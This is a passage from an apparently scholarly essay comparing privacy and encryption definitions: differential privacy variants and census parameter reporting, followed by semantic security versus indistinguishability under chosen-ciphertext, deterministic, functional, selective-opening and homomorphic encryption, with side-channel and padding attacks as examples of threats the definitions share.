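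But by Su's reasoning, one could equally conclude from the theorem that ε and δ, rather than testing, are the right language, provided one uses all the (ε, δ) pairs. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) gives a one-to-one correspondence between trade-off functions and privacy profiles, so any D that satisfies the axioms also depends on P and Q only through their privacy profile, which is a list of inequalities of the original kind.

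The theorem also does not show that the definitions agree. Two definitions can both depend only on the trade-off function and still rank mechanisms differently, just as average income and maximum income can rank two towns differently. Some summaries of the trade-off function are useless as measures of privacy. Dong and colleagues mention the measure that equals 0 for every pair of distributions, which satisfies the rule about processing but would make every mechanism count as private. Su accepts that the theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reasonable definition.

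The first axiom requires a privacy definition to compare what a mechanism publishes on two datasets that differ in one record. This is a substantive assumption, though it isn't about testing. Someone who shares Dalenius's view that a database should reveal nothing new about a person would reject it, and nothing in the theorem justifies it.

### Why two verdicts are not enough for Rényi divergence

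Several variants that handle repeated releases well use Rényi divergence, which for a chosen order λ > 1 is

D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) × log Σ P(y)^λ Q(y)^(1−λ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is a kind of average of the likelihood ratio P(y)/Q(y), and higher orders give more weight to outputs with large ratios. Rényi differential privacy limits D_λ for all neighbors at a chosen order. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used in 2020, requires D_λ to be at most ρλ at every order, for some number ρ.

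Dong and colleagues write that these variants "no longer have hypothesis testing interpretations". Balle and colleagues proved when a definition based on a divergence has a complete hypothesis-testing interpretation. Suppose an observer sorts the outputs into two bins, one for each verdict of a test, and calculates the divergence from the bin probabilities alone. The definition has a complete interpretation if and only if the best such sorting always recovers the full divergence.

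Ordinary differential privacy passes. For a given ε, its divergence is the largest value of

Pr(P ∈ S) − e^ε Pr(Q ∈ S)

over all sets S of outputs, and S and its complement are the two bins. Gaussian differential privacy also passes.

The hypothesis-testing reading fails for Rényi divergence with only three outputs. Let P give each output probability ⅓, and let Q give them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The divergence of order 2 is log(1.361), or 0.308. Merging two of the outputs gives at most log(1.296), or 0.260, which is reached by keeping the last output separate. The mechanism would therefore exceed a limit of 0.28 on this divergence, even though every two-verdict test stays within the limit.

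More bins help, but no finite number is always enough. The function t^λ is strictly convex, so putting two outputs with different likelihood ratios in the same bin lowers the sum. To preserve the sum, an observer must keep outputs with different ratios in separate bins, and there may be infinitely many ratios.

This is compatible with Su's theorem, which implies that the error rates of all two-verdict tests, taken together, determine Rényi divergence. A mechanism satisfies ordinary differential privacy if every test, checked separately, has a pair of error rates in the permitted region. Rényi divergence instead combines the whole trade-off function into one number, so a low stretch in one place can be offset by a high stretch in another. A limit on this number is therefore not equivalent to any fixed region of permitted error rates.

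A Rényi guarantee still implies limits on each test. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, proved that the best general bound comes from calculating the limit for every Rényi order and taking the strictest one at each false-alarm rate. These limits don't imply the original Rényi guarantee, so a policymaker who sees only the limits doesn't see the full guarantee.

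The definitions can also disagree about which mechanism is more private. Dong and colleagues compared randomized response with normal noise, setting μ equal to ε. With both equal to 1, the results are:

| Measure | Randomized response, ε = 1 | Normal noise, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Power with 1% false alarms | 2.7% | 9.2% |
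| Total variation distance | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Rényi divergence is lower for randomized response than for normal noise at every order above 1, which makes randomized response look safer, but total variation distance is lower for normal noise. The measures disagree because normal noise occasionally produces a very revealing result, and Rényi divergence gives these results extra weight. Such results help an observer who can tolerate few false alarms, but an observer who wants the smallest sum of the two error rates does better against randomized response.

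*Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes a proof task on whether the exact Rényi divergences at all orders determine the trade-off function, and vice versa. Even if each determines the other, the reversal remains, because two descriptions can contain the same information and still produce different rankings when compared point by point.

A definition can have a testing interpretation and still be a bad one. Total variation distance passes the two-bin criterion because there is always a set S for which dividing the outputs into S and its complement preserves the full distance. But a limit on total variation distance still allows an agency to pick one person at random and publish their full record.

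### A testing definition that leads back to differential privacy

In *Privacy and Statistical Risk*, Barber and Duchi (2014) started from that flaw. They first considered requiring only that the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1 − a, for some small a. This requirement limits total variation distance, so it allows the random-record mechanism. But it protects people only before the output appears.

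Barber and Duchi therefore required the total error to stay high even after the observer learns that the output lies in some set A, as long as A has probability at least δ under both datasets. If A is the set of all outputs that name Alice, the random-record mechanism produces an output in A with probability 1/n whether or not she smokes, and that output reveals whether she does. So the mechanism fails the new definition whenever δ is at most 1/n.

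The new definition was also flawed, because a mechanism could satisfy it while a processed version of the same output did not, which violates Su's second axiom. When Barber and Duchi required the condition to hold for every processed version, it became equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy, apart from changes in the constants.

This supports differential privacy better than Su's theorem does. The repaired condition limits sums of error rates and doesn't contain e^ε, yet it leads back to a limit on probability ratios. Each repair also has a justification apart from the equivalence, as the restriction to oblivious encryption schemes does. One stops an agency from exposing a random person, and the other stops it from weakening privacy by processing its own output. The support is limited because Barber and Duchi already knew the definition they came back to, and because they still compare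 datasets that differ in one record.

The constants also change substantially. By their formulas, differential privacy with ε = 0.1 guarantees the repaired condition with a = 0.345, but converting back guarantees only ε = 1.44. With δ = 0 and a 5% false alarm rate, this raises the limit on an observer's power from 5.5% to 21%. An agency that has to choose a parameter therefore can't treat the two definitions as interchangeable, even though they may be equivalent in theory.

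Barber and Duchi also compared definitions by how much accuracy a statistician loses under each. When estimating an average, the lowest achievable error is often similar under seemingly different definitions, although some weaker ones allow a smaller error when the data have many dimensions. Similar error doesn't imply similar protection, since one of the definitions they compared is the limit on total variation distance.

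### What practitioners report and test

The variants are not fully equivalent, because converting a guarantee from one to another can lose information. Analysts often use a Rényi variant to add up the privacy losses from many releases and then convert the total to one pair of ε and δ. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, observe that researchers still "almost always" report final guarantees as ε and δ.

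The 2020 US census shows what this conversion can hide. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the data used to redraw electoral districts, with δ = 10^−10. Taken at face value, this pair allows an observer with 1% false alarms to have almost 100% power. Terada and colleagues went back to the original zero-concentrated guarantee, with ρ = 2.63, and calculated the limits directly:

| False-alarm rate | Highest power under the original guarantee | ε that gives the same limit, with δ = 0 |
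|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 |

They also found that 19.61 is the sum of 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units. Adding the values of ρ before converting gives 17.44. A looser standard formula, which *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) describes as not generally optimal, gives 18.20 for the same guarantee.

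Terada and colleagues conclude that 19.61 shouldn't be the main basis for judging the census. That is fair, but their figures are only moderately reassuring, since a limit of 94.7% power with 5% false alarms leaves little protection. When they approximated the actual noise instead of relying on the guarantee alone, they estimated 74% power at the same false-alarm rate. Their limits also apply only to datasets that agree on the figures the bureau published exactly, such as state populations.

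*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends reporting μ instead, and Kulynych and Honkela offer ways to convert familiar values of ε into μ by matching an attacker's success. But μ can mislead when a mechanism doesn't use normal noise. Terada and colleagues compared Laplace and normal noise with equal variance. Laplace noise looks safer when measured by ε and δ, but normal noise looks safer when measured by μ, and which one is actually safer depends on the false-alarm rate.

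Even f-differential privacy can lose information. The easiest pair of neighboring datasets to tell apart may change with the false-alarm rate. The lowest missed-detection rates over all pairs may then form a curve that isn't convex, so no single trade-off function matches it. Terada and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the limit on power over a stated range of false-alarm rates, expressed as equivalent values of ε, along with the original guarantee.

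Trade-off functions are more common in auditing, where researchers attack a mechanism to test whether it is as private as its designers claim. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes an audit as checking a hypothesis such as "this algorithm is f-differentially private". *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also use trade-off functions. DP-SGD is a common method of training neural networks with added noise. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) argues that estimating the trade-off function directly is more practical than estimating many pairs of ε and δ and combining them.

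An audit produces false-alarm and missed-detection rates, so it can test a claimed trade-off function without any conversion. Suppose a company claims μ = 1, and an attack reliably achieves 40% power with 5% false alarms. At μ = 1, power can be at most 26% with that many false alarms, so the claim is false. If the company had converted its claim to ε = 4.38 and δ = 10^−5, the limit would have been 98.8%, and the attack would not have disproved it.

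## Whether the agreement survives stronger attackers and other kinds of encryption

Semantic security, indistinguishability and Yao's definition are equivalent against an eavesdropper who knows the public key and reads ciphertexts. Many attackers can do more, and some newer kinds of encryption do more than hide a message. If equivalence is a sign of a correct formalization, it should persist when researchers extend the definitions to these settings. They have tested this mostly by comparing extended versions of semantic security and indistinguishability.

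### Attackers who can request decryptions

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can get ciphertexts of its choice decrypted, for example by sending them to a server and watching how the server responds. It also receives a challenge, the ciphertext it is trying to break. In the strongest version, the adversary can request decryptions both before and after it sees the challenge, but it cannot request the decryption of the challenge itself.

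Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails against this attack, because multiplying a ciphertext by the public number y flips the encrypted bit. With the toy values N = 77 and y = 6, an adversary who sees the ciphertext 4 can compute 24 and request its decryption. The answer is 1, so 4 must encrypt 0. A scheme is non-malleable if nobody can change a ciphertext into another one whose message is related to the original message. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is malleable even though its encryptions are indistinguishable to an eavesdropper, so indistinguishability and non-malleability are not equivalent against eavesdroppers. They are equivalent against the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack, so strengthening the attacker can remove a difference between definitions as well as create one.

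Designers used to prove that a scheme has indistinguishable encryptions under chosen-ciphertext attack and then claim the strongest known security. As Watanabe, Shikata and Imai (2003) point out in *Equivalence between Semantic Security and Indistinguishability against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, this claim assumed that indistinguishability implies semantic security under the same attack, which nobody had strictly verified. They proved that it does, and Goldreich independently proved the same result.

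Their proof uses a third definition, non-dividability. The adversary sees a ciphertext and names a set of messages that has an efficient membership test. The scheme is secure if the encrypted message falls in this set hardly more often than an unrelated message from the same distribution. Learning that f(m) = v is the same as learning that m belongs to the set of messages on which f equals v, so non-dividability is equivalent to semantic security. They connect non-dividability with indistinguishability using essentially Dodis and Ruhl's distinguisher, which here checks which of the two messages is in the adversary's set. Bagherzandi, Mohajeri and Salmasizadeh later proved that semantic security and indistinguishability are equivalent without using the intermediate definition (*Relations between semantic security and indistinguishability*).

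The agreement survives when attackers can request decryptions, and the argument for it hardly changes, because this ability helps both kinds of adversary equally. The distinguisher can pass along every request from the predictor it runs, since both have the same access to decryptions and neither may ask for the challenge to be decrypted. The simulator in the definition of semantic security generates its own key pair, so it can answer requests itself.

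Watanabe and colleagues had to restate semantic security for the new setting, which gave them some freedom to pick a version that agreed with indistinguishability. In their version, the adversary chooses the function f after seeing the ciphertext, but f must be efficiently computable. To check that this version wasn't too weak, they proved that without decryption requests it implies an older version by Goldreich that also covers functions nobody can compute. If an adversary can predict such a function, the proof replaces the function with the adversary's own answer on a fresh encryption of the message, which is computable. The proof squares the advantage, so an advantage of 0.1 may shrink to 0.01.

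### Encryption without coin tosses

Deterministic encryption omits the coin tosses that Goldwasser and Micali introduced, to make encrypted databases searchable. Because the same name always produces the same ciphertext, a company that stores the database can sort the ciphertexts and find one among a billion in about 30 comparisons. With randomized encryption, it would have to check every record. But anyone can encrypt a guess and compare the result, so no deterministic public-key scheme satisfies the original definitions.

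*Deterministic Encryption* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2008) studied weaker definitions with two restrictions. First, every message must have negligible probability, which makes guessing useless. Second, the adversary must choose the message distribution and the fact it will try to learn without knowing the public key. Otherwise it could choose the last bit of the ciphertext as that fact.

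Bellare and colleagues proved that seven definitions are equivalent under these restrictions. Six are forms of semantic security. The fact to be learned can be anything, the answer to a yes-or-no question, or the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are about equally likely. For each of these, the benchmark is either a simulator or the adversary's own success when it receives the encryption of an unrelated message. The seventh definition is a form of indistinguishability, in which the adversary chooses two distributions and must tell which one the message came from. They write that such results are meant partly "to increase our confidence that we have the 'right' notion of privacy".

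The original proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability used a distribution with only two messages, which these definitions forbid. The new proofs use pairs of large distributions instead. Suppose an adversary can predict whether a random 128-bit message has some property that exactly half of all messages have. Splitting the messages by that property gives two distributions, each with 2^127 equally likely messages. Both satisfy the restriction, and the adversary can tell them apart.

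If only 1,000 messages had the property, each would have probability 1/1,000 in its distribution, and the definition would not allow the pair. The proof must therefore first turn every fact into a balanced question. It replaces a long answer with a single bit, which records whether a random selection of the answer's bits contains an odd number of ones. A correct answer always gives the correct bit, and a wrong answer gives it half the time, so the adversary keeps half of its advantage. The proof then uses randomly chosen hash functions to make the question roughly balanced.

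The agreement among the seven definitions is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent definitions would be, because six of the seven are variations on semantic security. All seven also share the two restrictions, so their agreement can't justify either one. For example, none of the definitions guarantees any security for a database column that contains one of ten possible diagnoses.

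The agreement also depends on covering every distribution that satisfies the restrictions, just as the original equivalence depended on covering every distribution of messages. If the definitions cover only uniformly random messages, the adversary's two distributions are identical, so its advantage is always 0 and even a scheme that sends messages in plain text has indistinguishable encryptions. Semantic security still rules that scheme out. For this reason, Bellare and colleagues used semantic security to prove that one of their own schemes, which is for uniformly random messages, is secure.

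### Keys that reveal only a function of the message

In functional encryption, different keys reveal different facts about the same ciphertext. An authority with a master key issues the other keys. For example, a cloud service that stores encrypted photographs might get a key that reveals the images containing a particular face and nothing about the rest. In *Functional Encryption*, Boneh, Sahai and Waters gave general definitions of such systems and their security.

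They first extended indistinguishability. The adversary collects some keys, chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. If any of its keys gave different results for the two messages, the adversary could use that key to identify the encrypted message every time. The definition therefore allows only pairs for which each of the adversary's keys gives the same result on both messages.

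This rule leaves nothing to test when a function never gives two messages the same value. A one-way permutation π, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, is one such function. A standard example raises a suitable fixed number to the power of the message x and takes the remainder modulo a large prime. With 3 as the fixed number and 7 as the prime, the messages 1 to 6 become 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. If a system should let everyone learn π(x) and nothing more about x, the obvious scheme is to publish π(x).

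Boneh and colleagues consider a scheme that encrypts a message x by publishing x itself. The scheme lets anyone compute π(x), as intended, but it hides nothing. It still satisfies the indistinguishability definition. The adversary may choose only messages with π(m₀) = π(m₁), and since π never repeats a value, m₀ and m₁ must be the same message. The adversary then has to distinguish two encryptions of the same message, so its advantage is 0.

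Semantic security rules this scheme out. An adversary that reads the ciphertext can output x, but a simulator that receives only π(x) would have to invert π to do as well.

This example involves no secret keys, which may seem a strange use of functional encryption, so Boneh and colleagues describe a version with one key, whose holder should learn only π(x). A scheme that encrypts x with ordinary public-key encryption and gives the holder the decryption key also satisfies the indistinguishability definition, although the holder learns x.

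The proof for plain encryption fails for functional encryption at the step where the simulator replaces the message with a string of zeros. In plain encryption, indistinguishability covers any two messages of the same length, so the zeros only have to match the message's length. In functional encryption, the simulator needs a dummy message that gives the same result as the real one under every key the adversary holds. If one of those keys computes a one-way permutation π, only the real message gives the same result, and finding it requires inverting π. The equivalence for plain encryption therefore relied on a suitable dummy always being easy to find.

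Boneh and colleagues conclude that indistinguishability is inadequate when an application depends on the function being hard to reverse. They propose a form of semantic security instead, but it cannot be achieved in the usual model of computation, even for identity-based encryption, a simple case in which each key decrypts the messages sent to one name.

The reason is that there are fewer possible keys than possible messages. Suppose keys are 1,000 bits long and someone encrypts 1,100 random bits to one name. The simulator has to produce fake ciphertexts before it learns the bits, and later produce a key that decrypts them to those bits. Once the ciphertexts are fixed, the 2^1000 possible keys can decrypt them to at most 2^1000 of the 2^1100 possible messages, so the simulator will almost certainly fail. To stop the simulator from choosing the ciphertexts later, the adversary hashes them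 into a short fingerprint and requests the key for the name that matches it before requesting the key that decrypts the bits. The definition becomes achievable in an idealized model where the hash function is random and the simulator may choose its outputs as it goes.

The replacement was also too weak in another way. Barbosa and Farshim, in *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*, consider a permutation π with a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes π easy to reverse. The setup procedure is supposed to destroy the trapdoor. But in Boneh and colleagues' definition the simulator runs the setup itself, so it can keep the trapdoor and recover x from π(x). The scheme that gives the key holder x instead of π(x) then counts as secure.

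Barbosa and Farshim wrote a new definition in which the simulator must use honestly generated parameters. To avoid the impossibility result, they require any key that an adversary requests after choosing a distribution of messages to give the same result for every message in that distribution. Adam O'Neill had also proposed a definition independently of Boneh and colleagues, and at least two other groups published new ones around the same time as Barbosa and Farshim.

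Under Barbosa and Farshim's definition, semantic security and indistinguishability agree again for functions that reveal either the whole message or nothing, as in plain encryption and identity-based encryption. For these functions, the simulator can easily find a dummy message. If one of the adversary's keys reveals the real message, the simulator receives that message too. If none does, the simulator can draw messages until it finds another that those keys don't reveal.

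Boneh and colleagues likewise claim an equivalence for a large class of schemes that reveal who may read a message but not the message itself. Their theorem shows that a scheme satisfying the indistinguishability definition can be modified, by hiding the message behind a hash value, so that it satisfies the stronger definition. This is weaker than equivalence in the usual sense, which would require the original scheme to satisfy the stronger definition without modification.

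Researchers thus kept indistinguishability for the kinds of functional encryption where it is adequate and proposed several competing forms of semantic security for the rest. The agreement between the two definitions in plain encryption did not show that both capture secrecy in general. When they were extended to functional encryption, indistinguishability accepted a scheme that publishes its messages, and semantic security had to be rewritten within a few years.

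### Attackers who open some of the ciphertexts

Suppose many people send encrypted messages to the same recipient, and an attacker who has recorded all the ciphertexts breaks into some of the senders' computers. The attacker learns those senders' messages and the random bits used to encrypt them, which cryptographers call opening the ciphertexts. In a selective-opening attack, the attacker sees all the ciphertexts before choosing which to open, and the question is whether the unopened messages stay secret. In another version, many recipients have separate keys, and the attacker steals some of the keys.

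The usual reduction fails to show that ordinary security is enough, even though each ciphertext has its own coin tosses. The reduction would have to place its target ciphertext among the others, and it couldn't open that ciphertext if the adversary asked. The messages may also be related, so the opened ones can provide information about the rest.

Researchers extended both definitions to this setting. In the simulation definition, a form of semantic security, a simulator that sees only the opened messages must do as well as the adversary. In the indistinguishability definition, the adversary opens some ciphertexts, receives either the true list of messages or a new list that agrees with it on the opened ones, and tries to tell which it received. The full version of this definition covers all message distributions, while the weak version covers only those for which an efficient algorithm can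 draw the new list.

These definitions differ from ordinary security and from each other. Bellare, Dowsley and colleagues (2011), in *Standard Security Does Not Imply Security Against Selective-Opening*, found the first schemes that are secure in the ordinary sense but not under selective opening. They assumed only that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. As in the impossibility result for functional encryption, the adversary hashes the ciphertexts and uses the result to decide which ones to open. The simulator must therefore fix its dummy ciphertexts before it learns any messages, then produce coin tosses that make them look like encryptions of the real messages. For many schemes no such coin tosses exist, because each ciphertext can encrypt only one message.

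Hofheinz, Rao and Wichs, in *Standard Security Does Not Imply Indistinguishability Under Selective Opening*, question how much this result shows. The schemes fail because they have no simulator, but nobody has shown how to recover an unopened message from them, so the simulation definition might be stronger than users need. To settle whether ordinary security is insufficient, they looked for a scheme that failed more obviously.

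Hofheinz and colleagues used secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces. The secret is F(0), where F is a random polynomial of degree k, and the pieces are F(1) through F(3k). Any k pieces reveal nothing about the secret, but any k + 1 determine it. If each piece is encrypted separately and an adversary opens k of the ciphertexts, the secret ought to stay hidden. They constructed an encryption scheme that is secure in the ordinary sense, even against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but from which this adversary always recovers the secret.

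The scheme's public key includes a scrambled program that contains the decryption key. The program takes 3k ciphertexts and uses a hash of them to select k that the user must open. If the opened messages all lie on a polynomial that also fits more than 2k of the 3k messages, the program outputs the secret. An ordinary adversary could try to learn about one challenge ciphertext by mixing it with ciphertexts of its own. The challenge affects the output only if exactly 2k + 1 messages fit the polynomial and all k selected messages are among them. For k = 100 and a random selection, the probability of this is about 2^−74.

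This result shows that ordinary security does not imply even the weak indistinguishability definition, but it relies on much stronger assumptions than the earlier result. It requires a hash function with special properties and a powerful form of program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that users can run it without learning its secrets. Hofheinz and colleagues also call the scheme "highly contrived".

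According to Böhl, Hofheinz and Kraschewski's *On definitions of selective opening security*, the simulation definition and the full indistinguishability definition don't imply each other. Their example of a scheme that satisfies only the simulation definition relies on a standard assumption that a problem related to discrete logarithms is hard. Their proof that a scheme can satisfy only the full indistinguishability definition assumes that some scheme satisfies that definition at all, and nobody knows of one. If none exists, the full definition trivially implies every other, because no scheme satisfies it. For attacks that steal recipients' keys, *Selective opening security for receivers* shows that the simulation definition is strictly stronger than the indistinguishability one.

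The original equivalence relied on the simulator being able to encrypt zeros as a dummy ciphertext and keep its coin tosses private. A simulator for selective opening must produce coin tosses that would have encrypted the real message to that same dummy ciphertext. Brunetta, Heum and Stam's survey, *SoK*, reports that most of the definitions become equivalent to ordinary security again if the adversary learns only the opened messages, without the coin tosses or keys. Ordinary security also implies the weak indistinguishability definition when senders choose their messages independently and the adversary breaks into senders' computers.

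The general equivalence fails, but Goldwasser and Micali's original scheme, which first motivated the definitions, satisfies the stronger simulation definition, as Böhl and colleagues note. The simulator can publish a square y in place of the usual non-square, and an adversary that can't tell the two apart won't notice. With the toy modulus 77 and y = 4, the ciphertext 36 is both 6² and 4 × 3², so the simulator can open it as 0 by showing x = 6 or as 1 by showing x = 3.

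Researchers haven't settled on one definition for selective opening. Brunetta and colleagues arrange the definitions in a hierarchy, from bottom to top: ordinary indistinguishability, the weak indistinguishability definition, the simulation definition, and non-committing encryption, in which a simulator must be able to open a dummy ciphertext as any message. Without openings, all four levels are equivalent. The full indistinguishability definition has mostly fallen out of use. When adversaries can steal recipients' keys, the top two levels can't be achieved without idealized hash functions.

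Brunetta and colleagues advise designers of encryption schemes to prove that their schemes meet the strongest definition they can, and designers of protocols that use encryption to rely on the weakest definition that is enough. This is sensible advice, but it matches definitions to different uses instead of identifying a single right one. They know of only one work that has used a definition of this kind to prove a larger protocol secure, so there is little experience to show which definition users need.

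### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted test results to a cloud service and get back an encrypted average. Designers normally prove that such schemes have indistinguishable encryptions against an adversary who sees the public key and the ciphertexts.

The hospital may then decrypt the average and publish it. A stronger definition therefore also lets the adversary see the decryption of any ciphertext that came honestly from encryption or from a computation on encrypted data, as long as the result doesn't reveal which of its two messages the scheme encrypted. This seems to give the adversary nothing new, because it knows the data and the computation and can work out the result on its own. PALISADE, a project that develops software for homomorphic encryption, describes this reasoning as well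 established for schemes that decrypt correctly.

In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that the two definitions are not equivalent for approximate schemes. These schemes work with decimal numbers and allow a small error in the result, which makes them useful for statistics and machine learning. Suppose the true average is 3 and the decrypted result is 3.0002. An adversary who knows the data can subtract 3 to learn the error. The error depends partly on the secret key, so enough published results can reveal the key. Li and Micciancio showed that the attack works against the main software libraries for such schemes, even though the schemes had valid proofs of ordinary indistinguishability.

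*Relations among new CCA security notions for approximate FHE* explains that the agreement had implicitly depended on correct decryption. If a scheme always decrypts correctly, a reduction can answer the adversary's requests by doing the calculation itself. With an approximate scheme, the reduction would also have to reproduce the error, which it can't do without the secret key. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, by contrast, the distinguisher can forward such requests because its own definition gives it access to decryptions.

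In 2024, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues showed in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* that several "exact" schemes also fail the stronger definition in their basic form. For a few years, researchers had thought that only approximate schemes had this problem. Exact schemes are meant to return exactly the right answer, but errors that build up during a computation can occasionally make decryption fail. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* explains that the two definitions are equivalent if decryption never fails, but that most practical schemes have a small probability of failure. An adversary who sees many results can wait for a failure, which can reveal something about the hidden errors.

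The equivalence still holds if the probability of failure is negligible, because even an adversary who requests polynomially many results will almost never see a failure. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) note that choosing such a probability stops the known attacks on exact schemes. For example, if each decryption fails with probability 2^−128, an adversary who obtains a billion results has a chance of about 2^−98 of seeing a failure. Designers had often allowed much larger failure probabilities to make computation faster. Their schemes therefore did not meet a condition of the equivalence theorem, although many people assumed the theorem applied.

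For approximate schemes, researchers chose the stronger definition. Li, Micciancio and colleagues, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, call it the appropriate target and meet it by adding random noise to decrypted results. The noise limits what an observer can infer from the error in those results, much as noise added to a published statistic limits what it reveals about one person's record. It also makes results less accurate, so Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, looks for ways to use less. Ordinary indistinguishability is still suitable when the key owner keeps the decrypted results private. For results that others will see, Black Alps' *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) describes researchers as divided over how to meet the stronger definition while keeping the schemes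 practical.

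## Threats that equivalent definitions miss together

Two definitions for homomorphic encryption disagreed about schemes that were already in use, and the disagreement exposed a real leak. Equivalent definitions can't expose a leak this way because they accept exactly the same systems. If one accepts a system that leaks in an unforeseen way, so do the others. The cause is usually an assumption that all the definitions share, for example about what the adversary can observe or what counts as one person's data.

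### Observations that the definitions leave out

Semantic security, indistinguishability and Yao's definition cover only keys, messages and ciphertexts. A real attacker may also be able to time the device, measure its power use or read its error messages. Cryptographers call attacks that use this information side-channel attacks. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, trace the importance of such attacks to at least the 1940s, but find no serious attempt to model them before the 2000s.

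One of their examples shows how an equivalence can make an omission more likely. A message authentication code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered a message. The usual definition lets an adversary request tags for messages of its choice and requires that it still can't produce a valid tag for a new message. A fuller definition would also let the adversary submit a message with a tag and learn whether the tag is valid. Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin proved that this ability doesn't help an adversary forge tags, which seems a good reason to leave it out.

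But a practical timing attack depends on verification requests. Suppose a server compares a submitted 16-byte tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. The attacker can tell from a slightly longer delay that one more byte is right. The attack needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 4,096 in all, although there are 2^128 possible tags. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a designer whose model has no verification requests would not think of this attack.

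Semantic security and indistinguishability would also remain equivalent if both definitions included the leak. Suppose a device takes longer to encrypt contracts with high salaries, and the adversary has a clock. Dodis and Ruhl's distinguisher can pass the running time to the predictor along with the ciphertext, and the rest of their proof stays the same. Since the definitions are equivalent with or without the clock, a designer can't use their equivalence to decide whether to include it.

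Cryptographers later developed definitions of leakage resilience, which let the adversary learn a limited amount about the key, such as half its bits. Koblitz and Menezes consider these definitions "woefully inadequate", because nobody can be sure that a device will stay within the limit. How much it leaks depends on its construction and on how close the attacker can get. They see no hope of finding a model that covers every side channel, and recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead.

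A designer can add dummy steps so that a device takes as much time and power to process a 0 in the key as a 1. But an attacker who can make the device malfunction may then find the zeros, because an error during a dummy step doesn't change the output.

### Padding failures in SSL and TLS

SSL and its successor TLS, which protect web traffic, relied for years on cipher block chaining (CBC). CBC encrypts a message in fixed-size blocks and combines each block with the previous ciphertext block. The sender attached an authentication tag to the message, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted the result. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that authenticating and then encrypting in this way is secure, and assured users that existing implementations were safe. His model left out the padding and assumed a new random starting value for every packet.

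Two years later, Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux published an attack that used the padding. A server rejected a ciphertext if either the padding or the tag was wrong, and an attacker could tell which was wrong, for example by timing the response. In CBC mode, flipping a bit in one ciphertext block flips the same bit in the next block of the decrypted message. A single zero byte is valid padding in TLS. The attacker puts the target block last and tries all 256 ways of changing the last byte of the block before it. If the secret byte is the letter "e", stored as 101, flipping the bits that make up 101 turns it into zero. The server accepts the padding and then rejects the tag, which almost always means that the byte was an "e".

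Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, whom Koblitz and Menezes quote, judged Krawczyk's proof mathematically correct but found that his model didn't accurately describe how the protocol works. TLS 1.1, released in 2006, specified that servers should check the tag even if the padding was wrong. This left a timing difference that people thought was too small to exploit.

In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the revised scheme secure under a new definition that also covers message length. They warned that the result might not apply if an attacker could tell different kinds of failure apart. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson told them apart by measuring the remaining time difference.

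Attackers also exploited the other detail missing from Krawczyk's model. TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of each packet as the starting value for the next, instead of choosing a random one, and in 2011 Duong and Rizzo built an attack on this. Another attack in 2014 exploited the padding in SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3 abandoned CBC in 2018, and Koblitz and Menezes say that it mandates Galois Counter Mode instead.

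The padding attacks work because a failed decryption reveals more than the fact that it failed. James Manger had used the same kind of information in 2001 against RSA-OAEP, a padded form of RSA. The equivalence that Watanabe and colleagues proved for chosen-ciphertext attacks does not protect against this, because under both of their definitions a decryption request returns either the message or a rejection with no further detail.

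### Messages that contain the key

The three definitions of 1986 also do not guarantee security when the message is the decryption key. Sloan notes in a footnote that protocol designers would often like to send an encrypted decryption key. Doing this would, for instance, give a trivial solution to verifiable secret sharing, in which the holders of the pieces can check that the pieces fit together.

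*Encryption-Scheme Security in the Presence of Key-Dependent Messages* (Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2002) shows that a scheme can have indistinguishable encryptions and still reveal its key to every eavesdropper when a user encrypts that key. The example modifies any secure scheme in which sender and receiver share one key K. The new scheme puts a 0 in front of every ciphertext, except that it encrypts the message K as a 1 followed by K. An adversary that chooses its own messages would have to guess K to trigger the exception, so the encryptions remain indistinguishable. Well-designed protocols rarely encrypt their own keys, but a backup program may do so if it encrypts a whole disk on which the key is stored.

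Black and colleagues defined security for key-dependent messages. Given many secret keys K₁, K₂ and so on, the adversary chooses an index j and a function g of all the keys. It then receives an encryption under Kⱼ of either g's output or an equally long string of zeros, and must tell which was encrypted. The function may return one of the keys, or the XOR of two of them.

The length of g's output must not depend on the keys. Otherwise the adversary could choose a g that returns 1 if a certain bit of a key is 1 and 00 if it is 0, then read that bit from the length of the ciphertext.

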